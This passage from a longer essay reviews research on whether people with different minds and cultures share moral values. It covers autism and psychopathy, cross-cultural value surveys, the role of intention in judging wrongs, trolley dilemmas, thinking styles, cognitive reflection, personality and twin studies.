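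This argument works only if "empathy" means the same thing in both conditions. But autistic people mainly have trouble with theory of mind, whereas psychopathic people mainly lack affective empathy. Comparing the two groups therefore shows that people can be moral without being good at reading minds, but not that they can be moral without caring how others feel. The facet results also count against Kennett. If psychopathic people ignored moral norms because they respond poorly to reasons in general, impulsiveness and irresponsibility should predict disregard for those norms better than callousness does.

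A defender of Kennett could point to conscientious autistic people with severe alexithymia. They would be a better counterexample, since alexithymia seems to go with less concern for others. But people who have trouble identifying their own emotions may still have them, so researchers would need to measure these people's concern for others directly.

In *Varieties of Moral Agency*, Victoria McGeer (2008) agrees with Kennett that sympathy is not the only source of morality, but denies that reason can replace emotion. McGeer thinks moral concern can come from several kinds of feeling, including compassion, concern about one's place in society and a desire for order and meaning. McGeer believes many autistic people rely heavily on the desire for order. Greenberg and colleagues' finding that systemizing predicts fairness scores only in autistic people fits this view, but the evidence that the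 groups differed was marginal.

A Kantian can reply that a desire for order isn't enough to make a motive moral, because a person could satisfy it by consistently enforcing a cruel rule. The reply has some force in Omar's case, because he returned the wallet to follow a rule about owners. If the local rule were "finders keepers", he might keep it, while Ruth would still picture the owner's panic. But sympathy also has limits, and Ruth might not have pictured anyone if the wallet had belonged to a bank.

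## Cross-cultural surveys and experiments

Omar presumably learned his rule about lost property from the people around him. Different societies teach different rules and, some psychologists think, different ways of reasoning. Since people everywhere have the same kind of brain, comparing societies shows how much upbringing and circumstances alone can make values differ.

### How much of the difference lies between countries

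Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of survey data: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. Each set used a different questionnaire, so the conclusions don't depend on the wording of any one questionnaire. Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and rejected the strong claim that culture determines values.

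Cross-cultural researchers divide the variance in people's answers into variance between country averages and variance among people in the same country. For values and personality traits, Hanel and colleagues report that the variance within countries is 9 to 15 times as large as the variance between them, so a person's country accounts for only about 6% to 10% of the total.

*Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* grouped 144,857 workers by language instead of country. Differences between the 31 language groups explained 7% to 17% of the variance in workers' values, depending on the value. They explained 3% to 12% of the variance in personality traits, and the shares for values were not significantly larger. The comparison is useful because few people think culture determines whether someone is outgoing or anxious.

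To see what these percentages mean, suppose that the averages of the groups follow a bell curve, and let *s* be the share of variance that lies between groups. Two groups picked at random then differ on average by

*d* = (2/√π) × √(*s*/(1 − *s*))

For *s* = 7% this gives a *d* of 0.31, and for *s* = 17% a *d* of 0.51, so the answers of two typical groups would overlap by 88% and 80% respectively. Among 31 groups, one would expect a much larger gap between the highest and lowest averages, about 1.1 standard deviations if *s* is 7% and 1.9 if it is 17%. With a gap of 1.9, the two groups would overlap by only 35%. So culture can explain little of the variation in the world's values even though some pairs of societies differ a great deal.

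Country explains little of the variation in many traits on which individuals differ widely, so a small share of variance between countries doesn't mean that people agree. If 90% of the variation in a value lies within countries, neighbours may disagree about it almost as much as people from different continents do. For people to share a value, the total variation must also be small. Fischer and Schwartz found small total variation only for some values. Those associated with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important to people everywhere, and people disagreed little about them.

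In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that people in most countries, on average, rank benevolence, self-direction and universalism near the top and power near the bottom. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that children aged 7 to 11 already show the ranking typical of adults. The 3,088 children came from Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand, which are culturally fairly similar. Still, a ranking that came from adult experience, such as working for a living, should not appear so early.

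A value belongs to a culture in the strong sense only if people within a country agree about it and countries differ on it. Fischer and Schwartz found this pattern only for conformity, the value people place on obeying rules and not upsetting others. This may be because the benefits of fitting in depend on how strictly everyone else does so, so one society could settle on a strict standard and another on a relaxed one.

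### What agreement on a questionnaire can hide

People can endorse the same value and mean different things by it. Two societies could both rank benevolence first, even if one counts only kin as "people close to us" and the other includes colleagues. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, use the example of abortion. Some people regard it as a private decision, and others, often for religious reasons, as a serious wrong. Both groups may care about life and personal freedom, and a survey that asked only about those ideals would record them as agreeing.

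Bentahila and colleagues also describe studies in which many acts that Americans saw as conventions or personal choices were moral matters to people in India and Brazil. The anthropologist Richard Shweder explained such findings with three kinds of ethics: autonomy, which protects individuals and their rights; community, which protects the group and the roles of its members; and divinity, which protects the soul and the natural order. He thought all three were available everywhere but that societies weighted them differently. In later studies, people in Western countries argued mostly from autonomy, while people in Eastern countries drew on both autonomy and community.

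Scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire show a similar difference of emphasis. Participants from South, East and South-East Asia scored higher on loyalty and sanctity than those from the United States, Canada, Britain and Western Europe. But the size of this gap is uncertain because the questionnaire has problems with comparisons between countries.

Measurement problems could also make countries look more similar than they are. People tend to rate themselves by comparison with those around them. A woman who is fairly traditional by world standards may rate herself as untraditional if her village is very traditional. If everyone did this, all countries' averages would move towards the middle. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect, and for national differences in how people use the rating scale, and concluded that neither explains their results. Similar schooling could also make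 students and teachers resemble one another across countries, but it can't explain the agreement in the two sets of surveys that used representative samples.

Researchers can look beyond the labels by asking people for their reasons. Kohlberg sorted these reasons into three broad levels: fear of punishment and self-interest, the expectations of society, and general moral principles. According to Bentahila and colleagues, a review of 45 studies in 27 countries found the first two levels in every culture, provided that the researchers used the participants' own language and adapted the stories. A later review of 75 studies in 23 countries reached the same conclusion. Neither review found that the third level is universal, though this may be due more to Kohlberg's scoring than to how people reason. His scoring reserves the highest level for arguments about justice and individual rights, so an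 equally thoughtful argument from duty to one's family could get a lower score.

### Innocent intent in ten societies

How people apply their values to particular cases is a separate question. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest experiment on this question across very different societies, which concerned accidents. Researchers told stories to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were traditional small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine.

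In the stories, a man takes someone's bag, poisons a village well, hits another man or eats forbidden food. Some versions describe the act as deliberate and others as accidental, as when he mistakes the bag for his own. Two more versions leave out his intention but give him a motive to do it or to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and what others would think of him. The three ratings were closely correlated.

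Across all ten societies, a bad intention or motive multiplied by 5 the odds that people judged an act one step more harshly on a five-point scale. It multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but by only 1.5 for eating forbidden food, which could be chance. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no reliable overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on Yasawa, a Fijian island. In those two societies, and among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, it made little or no difference to judgements of theft and poisoning.

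The statistical model behind these results uses the logarithm of the factor, which averages 1.62 across societies with a standard deviation of 0.51. If the logarithm follows a bell curve, the factor should fall between about 1.8 and 14 in 95% of societies. On these figures, people in nearly all societies judge deliberate wrongs more harshly than innocent ones, but the importance of the distinction ranges from slight to decisive.

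Participants also judged a man who hit someone but had an excuse. In all ten societies people were much more lenient if he was defending himself, or if the other man stood between him and a bucket he needed to put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa they were also more lenient if he was mentally ill, or if he wrongly thought he was stopping a fight. On Yasawa neither excuse made people more lenient. People were not more lenient in any society towards a man who hit a weaker person because he sincerely believed that toughening people up this way was praiseworthy. People in all ten societies apparently think that at least some of their moral rules apply to people who reject them.

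Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue against the idea that some cultures simply pay less attention to people's mental states. In Madagascar, many people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related, so they treat the couple's ignorance as irrelevant. But the same people distinguish sharply between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and on purpose. Americans also ignore intentions in some contexts. Those without legal training disregard them when judging speeding but not reckless driving, and they hold a truck driver who hits a cyclist more liable if the trip was for business.

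Barrett and Saxe also cite the ten-society experiment, in which differences between societies in how they judge particular wrongs account for about twice as much variance as differences in how much weight they give to intention (0.64 compared with 0.26). But the larger figure covers deliberate and innocent acts together, so it would be high if some societies thought theft worse than assault and others thought the reverse, even if all treated intention the same way. A better test of Barrett and Saxe's view is how much the differences between societies in the weight they give to intention change from one wrong to another. Barrett and colleagues estimated this variance in a separate model at 0.23, about the same as the 0.26 for the general difference. The data therefore support both a general difference between societies in the weight they give to intention and a difference that depends on the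 kind of wrong.

The excuses are also weaker evidence than they seem. All ten societies excused self-defence, and Barrett and Saxe infer from this that no society disregards mental states altogether. But people could excuse self-defence without considering anyone's thoughts, because anyone can see a threat such as a man with a knife or a burning house.

Barrett and Saxe describe a more informative experiment by Rita McNamara's team. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidents more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent or North Americans did. But when the researchers first directed participants' attention to thoughts instead of actions, the Yasawans' judgements changed more than the other groups' did. The Yasawans could evidently take thoughts into account, but probably did so less by default. Some Pacific societies have a norm against speculating about other people's minds. The Ku Waru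 of highland Papua New Guinea say that nobody can know what another person thinks, yet Ku Waru parents talk to their children about lying and deceit much more often than North American parents do. The norm may make people wary of what others say about their own intentions, rather than unaware that others have intentions.

Social arrangements are another possible explanation. In a reanalysis of the ten-society data, people from societies with tighter kinship excused mistakes less. Where a whole family must compensate another for a death, the killer's intent may matter little. Of 38 societies with relevant information in an archive of ethnographies, 16 had rules that imposed the same penalty for at least some harms, usually killings, whether or not they were intentional. But people can pay compensation without accepting blame, and participants in the ten-society experiment rated the badness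 of the act as well as the punishment. People may also disagree about what counts as careless. If water is scarce, putting any substance in the village well may seem reckless even to people who readily forgive other accidents.

These differences between societies can be compared with the difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in Moran and colleagues' study, which was about 1.1 standard deviations for accidental harm. Barrett and colleagues' model places each judgement on a continuous scale of severity. Within a society, judgements on this scale have a standard deviation of about √(3.29 + 0.81) ≈ 2.0, where 3.29 is the random variation the model assumes and 0.81 is the variance between individuals. The weight of intention varies between societies with a standard deviation of 0.51, so two societies picked at random would differ by about 0.3 standard deviations of individual judgements,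 and the two most different of ten by about 0.8.

The comparison is rough, because the studies used different rating scales, and Moran and colleagues' figure covers only accidents, while this one measures the gap between innocent and deliberate acts. But the largest differences between societies seem roughly similar in size to the difference associated with autism. A norm may therefore be able to produce much the same pattern of judgements as difficulty with theory of mind.

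### Sacrifices and distant wrongs

Across cultures, people's judgments of sacrificial dilemmas follow a very stable pattern, but their overall willingness to sacrifice one person to save others varies widely. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, cite a 2020 survey of 42 countries by Edmond Awad's team in which 81% of participants chose to divert the trolley and 51% chose to push the man. In every country, people objected more when the sacrifice required physical contact or used the victim as a means of saving the others. In 2022, Bence Bago's team tested people in 45 countries and also found stronger objections to sacrifices that required physical force in every cultural region. They found no strong relationship between a country's individualism and its participants' answers.

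Both surveys missed people without internet access, including most members of small-scale societies. Winking and Koster therefore tested people in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. They used the trolley stories and also wrote versions about a cattle stampede, in which someone can save five men by closing a gate that sends the herd towards one man, or by pushing a man off a fence into its path. The villagers might have been especially willing to sacrifice one person, because people tend to be more willing when they picture the five as friends or relatives, and villagers who all know one another might picture them that way. But people with little schooling should refuse more often according to a popular theory, in which accepting the sacrifice takes effortful deliberation and refusing it comes from a quick emotional response.

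The villagers accepted the sacrifices more often than previously tested populations. They also did not show the usual omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act. Members of a Maya community in Mexico did not show it either in an earlier study. The high acceptance rate counts against predicting a society's moral judgements from its members' level of formal education, although one village is a small basis for any general rule.

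The Yali of Papua, Indonesia, chose to sacrifice one man to save five less often than any other population tested. The researchers who studied them think many feared revenge by the victim's relatives. Someone who refuses for that reason is weighing consequences, even though refusing is counted as the "deontological" answer. Two societies can therefore disagree about the dilemma because a killing has different consequences in each, rather than because they value lives differently.

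People in different societies also seem to care less about remote wrongs. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked 237 adults in five small-scale societies, Storozhnitsa and California about seven serious wrongs, such as theft, rape and wife-beating. Participants rated each act, then rated it again as if a local authority had called it "not bad", as if it had happened long ago, and as if it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad when they were distant in time or place. An authority's approval also made the acts seem less bad, reliably in four societies and as a weaker trend in the other three.

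Fessler and colleagues contrast this result with the theory that people treat moral rules as applying at all times and places, regardless of what authorities say. They argue that condemning others mainly benefits people when it affects those they live among, so evolution would have made distant wrongs trouble them less. The method may exaggerate the effect. Participants rated the same act several times in a fixed order, which could have led them to think their answers ought to change, and anyone who began at "extremely bad" could change their rating only by becoming more lenient. Participants could also judge an act less harshly and still condemn it, so the results are compatible with people everywhere thinking that distant rape and theft are wrong. If Fessler and colleagues are right about the tendency, though, partiality is one of the things humans share. An AI system that cared equally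 about all victims would differ from most people in this respect, even if it condemned the same acts.

### Analytic and holistic thinking

Richard Nisbett and other psychologists distinguish two thinking styles that they expect to vary with culture. Analytic thinkers focus on an object and the category it belongs to, and holistic thinkers attend to its context and its relations to other things. An analytic thinker describing a picture of a fish tank might begin with the largest fish, and a holistic thinker might begin with the water and plants. People in East Asia have tended to think more holistically than people in the West. Nisbett traces the difference to ancient Greek philosophy, which considered objects apart from their surroundings, and to Confucianism, which emphasised harmony.

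A parallel distinction concerns social orientation. Independent people see themselves as separate individuals with their own goals, while interdependent people see themselves as part of a web of relationships. The distinction involves values as well as self-description. Researchers infer an interdependent or collectivist outlook from values such as duty to the group, social harmony and respect for authority.

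More interdependent societies also seem to think more holistically. *Dimensions of Holistic Thinking*, by Wong, Wyer and colleagues, lists several examples. Russians are more interdependent than Americans and think more holistically. They are also more interdependent than Germans and pay more attention to context in visual tasks. Northern Italians are more independent than southern Italians and more analytic when sorting things into categories. But even if the two traits were unrelated, three independent comparisons would all fit this pattern one time in eight, and these three are not independent, because Russia appears in two of them.

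The broad contrast between East and West is also less well supported than it once seemed. A review that Wong and colleagues cite found Americans no less collectivist than Koreans and more collectivist than Japanese. *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries* (Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered study that tested 993 university students on simple visual tasks in countries including Germany, Brazil, Ghana and Taiwan. According to the University of the Philippines' account of the study, performance did not divide along East–West lines, and Filipino students performed much like Slovak ones.

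Whether different minds can share values is mainly a question about individuals, so it matters more whether holistic thinkers tend to be interdependent than whether holistic societies do. Jinkyung Na's team tested this in 2010 with ten measures of social orientation and ten of thinking style. Gonzalez, a member of the team, explains in *If you find a correlation at the cultural level* (2011) that the social measures differed between groups as expected but barely correlated with one another across individuals. The measures of thinking style gave similar results. Someone who sorted objects holistically was no more likely than anyone else to explain events holistically.

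If people's scores on the ten tests of holistic thinking don't correlate, individuals have no general holistic style that could shape their values. Random error in the tests could also produce low correlations. To check whether individual patterns last, Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2020), in *Culture and personality revisited*, tested 485 Americans and Canadians twice, a month apart. Each person's pattern of results was stable, although the measures still barely correlated with one another. In another study, with 233 Americans and 433 Japanese, the two countries differed in the usual ways, but correlations among the measures were again negligible. People seem to have lasting habits of thought that don't fall along a single dimension from analytic to holistic.

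Wong and colleagues suggest that the dimension is really several dimensions. A person may respond to a pattern as a whole, relate each element to its background, or relate the elements to one another. Participants from India, Hong Kong, North America and Britain differed in how much they did each, but these differences were generally unrelated to social orientation. When a short exercise induced a particular style, the group differences on the corresponding tasks disappeared. If a short exercise can change how people approach these tasks, their long-standing values are unlikely to depend closely on that approach.

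### Why a link between societies need not hold for individuals

Smith and Bond (2019) explain in *Cultures and Persons* that psychologists usually measure a "cultural difference" by averaging the answers of comparable people in each country. These averages show which traits are common in the same society, but not whether the same individuals have them.

Suppose schools in one country teach both formal logic and individual rights, while schools in another teach neither. People in the first country will on average be more analytic and value independence more, so the two traits will be perfectly correlated across the two countries. But within the first country, the pupils who are best at logic may care no more about rights than their classmates do, because the schools caused both traits and neither trait caused the other.

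For individuals from many societies taken together, the correlation between two traits is

*r* = *b*√(*s*₁*s*₂) + *w*√((1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂))

where *b* is the correlation between the averages of societies, *w* is the correlation within each society (assumed to be the same everywhere), and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of each trait's variance that lie between societies. If both shares are 10%, which is roughly the figure for values, and *w* is zero, then even a perfect correlation between societies (*b* = 1) gives an *r* of only 0.10. One trait would then account for 1% of the variation in the other. A striking pattern on a map can therefore be almost useless for predicting what a particular person values.

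The two correlations can have opposite signs. *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* gives an example from American politics: wealthier people were more likely to vote conservative, but wealthier states were more likely to vote liberal. A rich state may differ from a poor one in its cities, industries and churches, and these affect how both rich and poor residents vote.

Wong and colleagues discuss another way the link can disappear within a society. Its members may share a goal, such as getting on well with their group, but pursue it in different ways. One person defers to others' opinions, while another works hard on joint projects. Both behaviors will be more common there than in a society without that goal, but someone who does one need not do the other.

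A link between societies can also hold for individuals, so researchers have to test both. *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* describes five studies of scientists who list colleagues as authors on papers those colleagues did not contribute to. Collectivist scientists were more inclined to do this than individualist ones, both between cultures and within a culture. However, the studies concern how one social value affects conduct and did not involve thinking style. The holistic measures also did not agree with one another, which leaves open whether a narrower habit of thought, such as questioning one's first answer, predicts what a person values.

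## Thinking style, personality and twin studies

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, measures whether people question their first answer. If this habit shapes values, people who do well on the test should value different things from neighbours who grew up with the same rules and schools. Most researchers who have looked for such a difference used sacrificial dilemmas.

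### Reflection and sacrificial dilemmas

The dual-process theory of moral judgement holds that accepting a sacrifice takes deliberation, while refusing it is a quick emotional response. If so, reflective people should accept more sacrifices. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested this in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* by giving people the reflection test just before the dilemmas. Taking the test first made people accept more sacrifices, and those who did well on it accepted the most.

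Other researchers have tried to change how much people deliberate by rushing, tiring or distracting them, or by encouraging them to think. A meta-analysis of 68 such results, from 14,003 people, found that the average effect was in the direction the theory predicts but was not statistically significant. A few minutes of distraction may be too weak a test of the effects of lifelong habits, so the theory depends largely on comparisons between people who differ in how they usually think.

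In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) made this comparison with ordinary dilemmas in 1,236 people, using reasoning tests and questionnaires about how much people enjoy and rely on careful thought. The average relationship was positive, but the data were about 2.5 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one, which is only weak evidence against a relationship. Intelligence was no better a predictor, as its correlation with accepting sacrifices was −0.02 in three studies with a total of 675 people, and the true value probably lies between −0.10 and 0.06.

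To separate concern for outcomes from reluctance to do harm, Patil and colleagues tested another 2,125 people with process dissociation, a simpler relative of the CNI model. Each dilemma has two versions. In one, scientists harm animals to develop a life-saving drug, and in the other, they do it to develop a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth. The method assumes that a person follows the better outcome with probability *U*, and otherwise rejects the harm with probability *D*. If *R* is the share of harmful acts that someone rejects, then

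*U* = *R*(trivial benefit) − *R*(large benefit)

*D* = *R*(large benefit) / (1 − *U*)

Two people who each reject 40% of the acts with a large benefit would look the same on an ordinary dilemma. If the first rejects 80% of the acts with a trivial benefit, they have a *U* of 0.40 and a *D* of 0.67. If the second rejects 45% of those acts, they have a *U* of 0.05 and a *D* of 0.42.

Patil and colleagues found that people who reasoned more had a higher *U* and, on average, about the same *D*. Some of their evidence comes from a computer game, which helps because people may describe themselves as more thoughtful than they are. Players choose spaceships that fly to planets with treasure. Those who worked out which ship goes to which planet tended to have a higher *U* than those who just repeated whatever choice last won treasure. But only some of the reasoning measures predicted *U* significantly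 on their own. With roughly 200 to 250 people per questionnaire, even a correlation of about 0.13 would have been significant, so the typical relationship is probably weak.

The kind of reasoning also seems to matter. Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not all who ponder count costs*, found that people who did well on arithmetic problems such as the bat and ball had a higher *U* but not a higher *D*, while people who did well on logic problems had a higher *U* and *D*. In a typical logic problem, people judge whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals". The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. The relationship with *D* also varied across Patil and colleagues' measures by more than chance would explain, so the average of about zero may combine positive and negative relationships.

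Some psychologists doubt that reflective people care more about outcomes than others do. *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* (Royzman, Landy and Leeman, 2015) links reflection to "moral minimalism", the view that the sacrifice is allowed but not required, whereas a utilitarian would say it is required. *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* (Gouiran and Cova, 2024) reports two studies, of 455 and 428 people, which found that reflective people are more lenient in their moral judgements and that this leniency helps to explain why they accept more sacrifices.

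Process dissociation can rule this out only if lenient people also excuse the cosmetics company, and so have a lower *D*. But they may be lenient only about hard cases. If the person who rejected 80% and 40% rejected 80% and 30% instead, *U* would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, while *D* would fall only from 0.67 to 0.60. The method would then count much of their leniency as concern about outcomes.

Dilemmas about sacrificing oneself help test whether utilitarian judgements reflect more than leniency towards people who harm others, since such leniency is no reason to give up one's own life. Earlier evidence on these dilemmas was mixed, but Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, links reflection with utilitarian judgements about sacrificing oneself as well as others. However, Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning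 enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which thinking about the reasons for their choice made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

Reflection seems to have a small effect on how people settle a conflict between two things they already care about. There is little sign that it makes them care less about victims, since on average the better reasoners in Patil and colleagues' studies were just as averse to doing harm as the others.

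### Reflection, intelligence and moral priorities

Thinking style might still affect what people regard as a moral matter. Psychologists including Joseph Paxton and Gordon Pennycook argue that reasoning helps form moral beliefs and doesn't merely justify them afterwards. In most studies, people who often question their intuitions are also less religious and less conservative, though *Bound Together for God and Country* (Reynolds et al., 2020) lists several exceptions. Reynolds et al. propose that people who rarely question their intuitions put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, but no more weight on care and fairness.

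Similarly, people who trust their intuitions condemn unconventional acts more strongly, even after researchers control for how harmful each person thinks the acts are. In an experiment with 236 people, encouraging participants to deliberate made them less condemning overall. But those who trusted their intuitions still condemned the acts more than the others did, so the difference may not come simply from how long people think.

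The evidence on intelligence seems contradictory. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates gave reasoning tests and the revised moral foundations questionnaire to two groups of British adults (463 and 857 people). Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* that people with higher reasoning scores endorsed all six foundations less strongly, including care and equality. The associations were modest but nearly the same in both groups, and Zakharin and Bates had registered their hypotheses before the second study.

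Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, measured Schwartz's values in 15,552 Australian adults. More intelligent participants placed more importance on benevolence, universalism and self-direction, and less on security, tradition and conformity. So intelligent people appear to care more about others on this questionnaire but less on the other.

The two results are compatible if the Schwartz scores were centred on each person's own average and the moral foundations scores were not. Suppose one person rates care at 5 and tradition at 4, while another rates them at 4.5 and 2.5. The second person rates both lower, but care is 1 point above that person's average and only 0.5 above the first person's. Someone may also rate everything lower because they use the scale more cautiously.

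The Australians completed the tests as part of a job application, which gave them a reason to appear considerate. Hedrih (2024) reports in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* that all the associations were weak and came mostly from verbal ability, which depends on what people have learned. Abstract reasoning was related only to security and tradition. This suggests that education, or something that goes with it, matters more than abstract reasoning.

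Behavior is less ambiguous evidence than either questionnaire. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* reports that male military recruits who scored one standard deviation higher on a cognitive test were 40% more likely to donate to charity and 31% more likely to vote. Women showed a similar pattern. Donating and voting also depend on money and information, so the recruits with higher scores may not have been kinder. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence makes people indifferent to others.

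### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: openness to experience, agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, combined 60 studies that related these traits to Schwartz's ten values. Agreeable people value benevolence more (a correlation of 0.61) and power less (−0.42). People high in openness value self-direction more (0.52) and tradition less (−0.31). Conscientious people value security more (0.37). Emotional stability had no reliable relationship with any of the values.

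These figures are corrected for random error in the questionnaires by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. For agreeableness and benevolence, the observed average correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.61 if both scales have a reliability of about 0.74.

Extraverts value pleasure slightly more than introverts do, with a correlation of 0.20, which makes a good example of what a weak relationship looks like. Extraversion explains 4% of the variation in how much people value pleasure. A common way to picture this is a 60/40 split, in which 60% of the more extraverted half are also in the upper half on valuing pleasure, compared with 40% of the less extraverted half. That is exact when both measures have only two possible scores. If both follow bell curves, the share is

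1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.20, this gives 56%, so the split is nearer 56/44. The same formula gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the more extraverted one also values pleasure more. For agreeableness and benevolence it gives 65% with the observed correlation and 71% with the corrected one. Even the strongest relationship between a trait and a value therefore leaves plenty of disagreeable people who value kindness.

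Parks-Leduc and colleagues conclude that traits with more cognitive content are more closely related to values. This seems to contradict the evidence that caring matters more than reasoning. They rely on research in which judges classified the items in personality questionnaires and found that openness items were largely about thinking and emotional stability items largely about feeling.

But openness is partly a desire for new ideas, so it is a motivational trait as well as a cognitive one. Its correlation with intelligence is only about 0.20. Emotional stability reflects how easily a person gets upset, whatever the cause, so two people may be equally anxious, one about a stranger's illness and the other about a bank balance. The strongest relationship involves agreeableness, which includes a tendency to help others. The results therefore don't show that emotions are unimportant to values,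 or that better reasoners have different values.

The table compares several predictors. The figures for empathy and systemizing come from Greenberg and colleagues' general sample. The figure for psychopathic traits comes from Marshall and colleagues, and the figure for agreeableness comes from Parks-Leduc and colleagues, before they corrected for error.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Correlation | Variance explained |
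|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Accepting sacrifices | −0.02 | under 0.1% |
| Systemizing | Care | −0.09 (women), −0.04 (men) | under 1% |
| Psychopathic traits | Care | −0.26 | 7% |
| Empathy | Care | 0.29 (women), 0.28 (men) | 8% |
| Agreeableness | Benevolence | 0.45 | 20% |

Traits that involve concern for others predict values much better than purely cognitive traits do, but overlap between questionnaires again exaggerates the gap. An agreeableness scale measures whether a person is helpful, and a benevolence scale measures whether helping matters to them. The questionnaire with short portraits of people even combines values and habits in the same portrait. One describes a woman who thinks it important to live in secure surroundings and who "avoids anything that might endanger her safety". In Parks-Leduc and colleagues' data, this questionnaire produced higher correlations than a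 more abstract one for 10 of the 15 relationships they had predicted.

The same person also answers both sets of questions, so someone who wants to seem kind can choose flattering answers on both. Ratings from friends or records of behavior would reduce this problem, but they wouldn't show which comes first. A person may become helpful because they value helping, or may come to value helping after years of looking after younger siblings.

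More recent work on darker traits fits the same pattern. *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating attitude to other people). People with more of these traits tend to care more about values such as power and achievement, and less about the welfare of others.

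Culture seems to have little effect on which traits go with which values. Parks-Leduc and colleagues tested whether a country's individualism changed any of 50 relationships between traits and values. It changed four, and chance alone would produce two or three. But most of their data came from fairly individualistic countries. *Motivational Basis of Personality Traits*, which covers 9,935 people in 14 countries, found that the relationships did vary with threats such as scarce resources and restrictive institutions.

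### How twin studies work

Personality and values could be correlated because the same genes affect both, or because the same upbringing does. Twin studies are meant to separate genes from upbringing by comparing identical twins, who have essentially the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of either kind usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in their values than fraternal twins are, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

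Let *G* be the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences, *H* the share from differences between homes, and *E* the rest, which includes individual experience and measurement error. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are

identical twins: *r*ᵢ = *G* + *H*

fraternal twins: *r*f = *G*/2 + *H*

so that *G* = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*f), *H* = 2*r*f − *r*ᵢ and *E* = 1 − *r*ᵢ. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on how much they value tradition and fraternal twins at 0.3, genes account for 40% of the variation, the home for 10%, and individual experience and error for 50%.

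Measurement error can make up a large part of the last figure. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, then 30% of the variation is noise, and individual experience accounts for only 20%. Genes would then account for 57% of the variation that isn't noise (0.4/0.7).

### What they have found about values

In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath (2011) studied 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Genes accounted for 34% of the variation in whether children preferred tradition and security to novelty and independence, and 49% of the variation in whether they put others' welfare ahead of their own power and success. Individual experience and error explained the rest, and the shared home explained none of the variation. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam found genetic effects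 on three groups of values in 174 pairs of Israeli twins aged seven.

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviews all the published twin studies of values. In most studies and for most values, identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did. Genes generally had a stronger effect than the shared home, and individual experience contributed to every value. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. Significant estimates from small studies tend to be too high, so the typical heritability is probably in the lower part of this range.

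Results for moral foundations are less consistent. One study found little evidence that they are heritable. In a review posted on the moral psychology website The Righteous Mind, a referee objects that the study measured the foundations badly in its first wave of twins. Zakharin and Bates (2022) later analysed two samples totalling 2,020 people and found significant heritability for two broad groups of moral concern, one about protecting individuals and one about holding groups together.

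The two sides of utilitarianism, impartial concern for everyone's welfare and willingness to harm some people for the greater good, also seem to be heritable. Bates used a questionnaire that measures them separately. According to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, heritability was 58% for impartial concern and 42% for willingness to harm in a sample of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia.

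All these numbers depend on assumptions. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the simple model counts the effect as genetic and overestimates *G*. But people often marry someone with similar politics or religion, so fraternal twins may share more than half of the relevant genes, which would make the model underestimate *G*.

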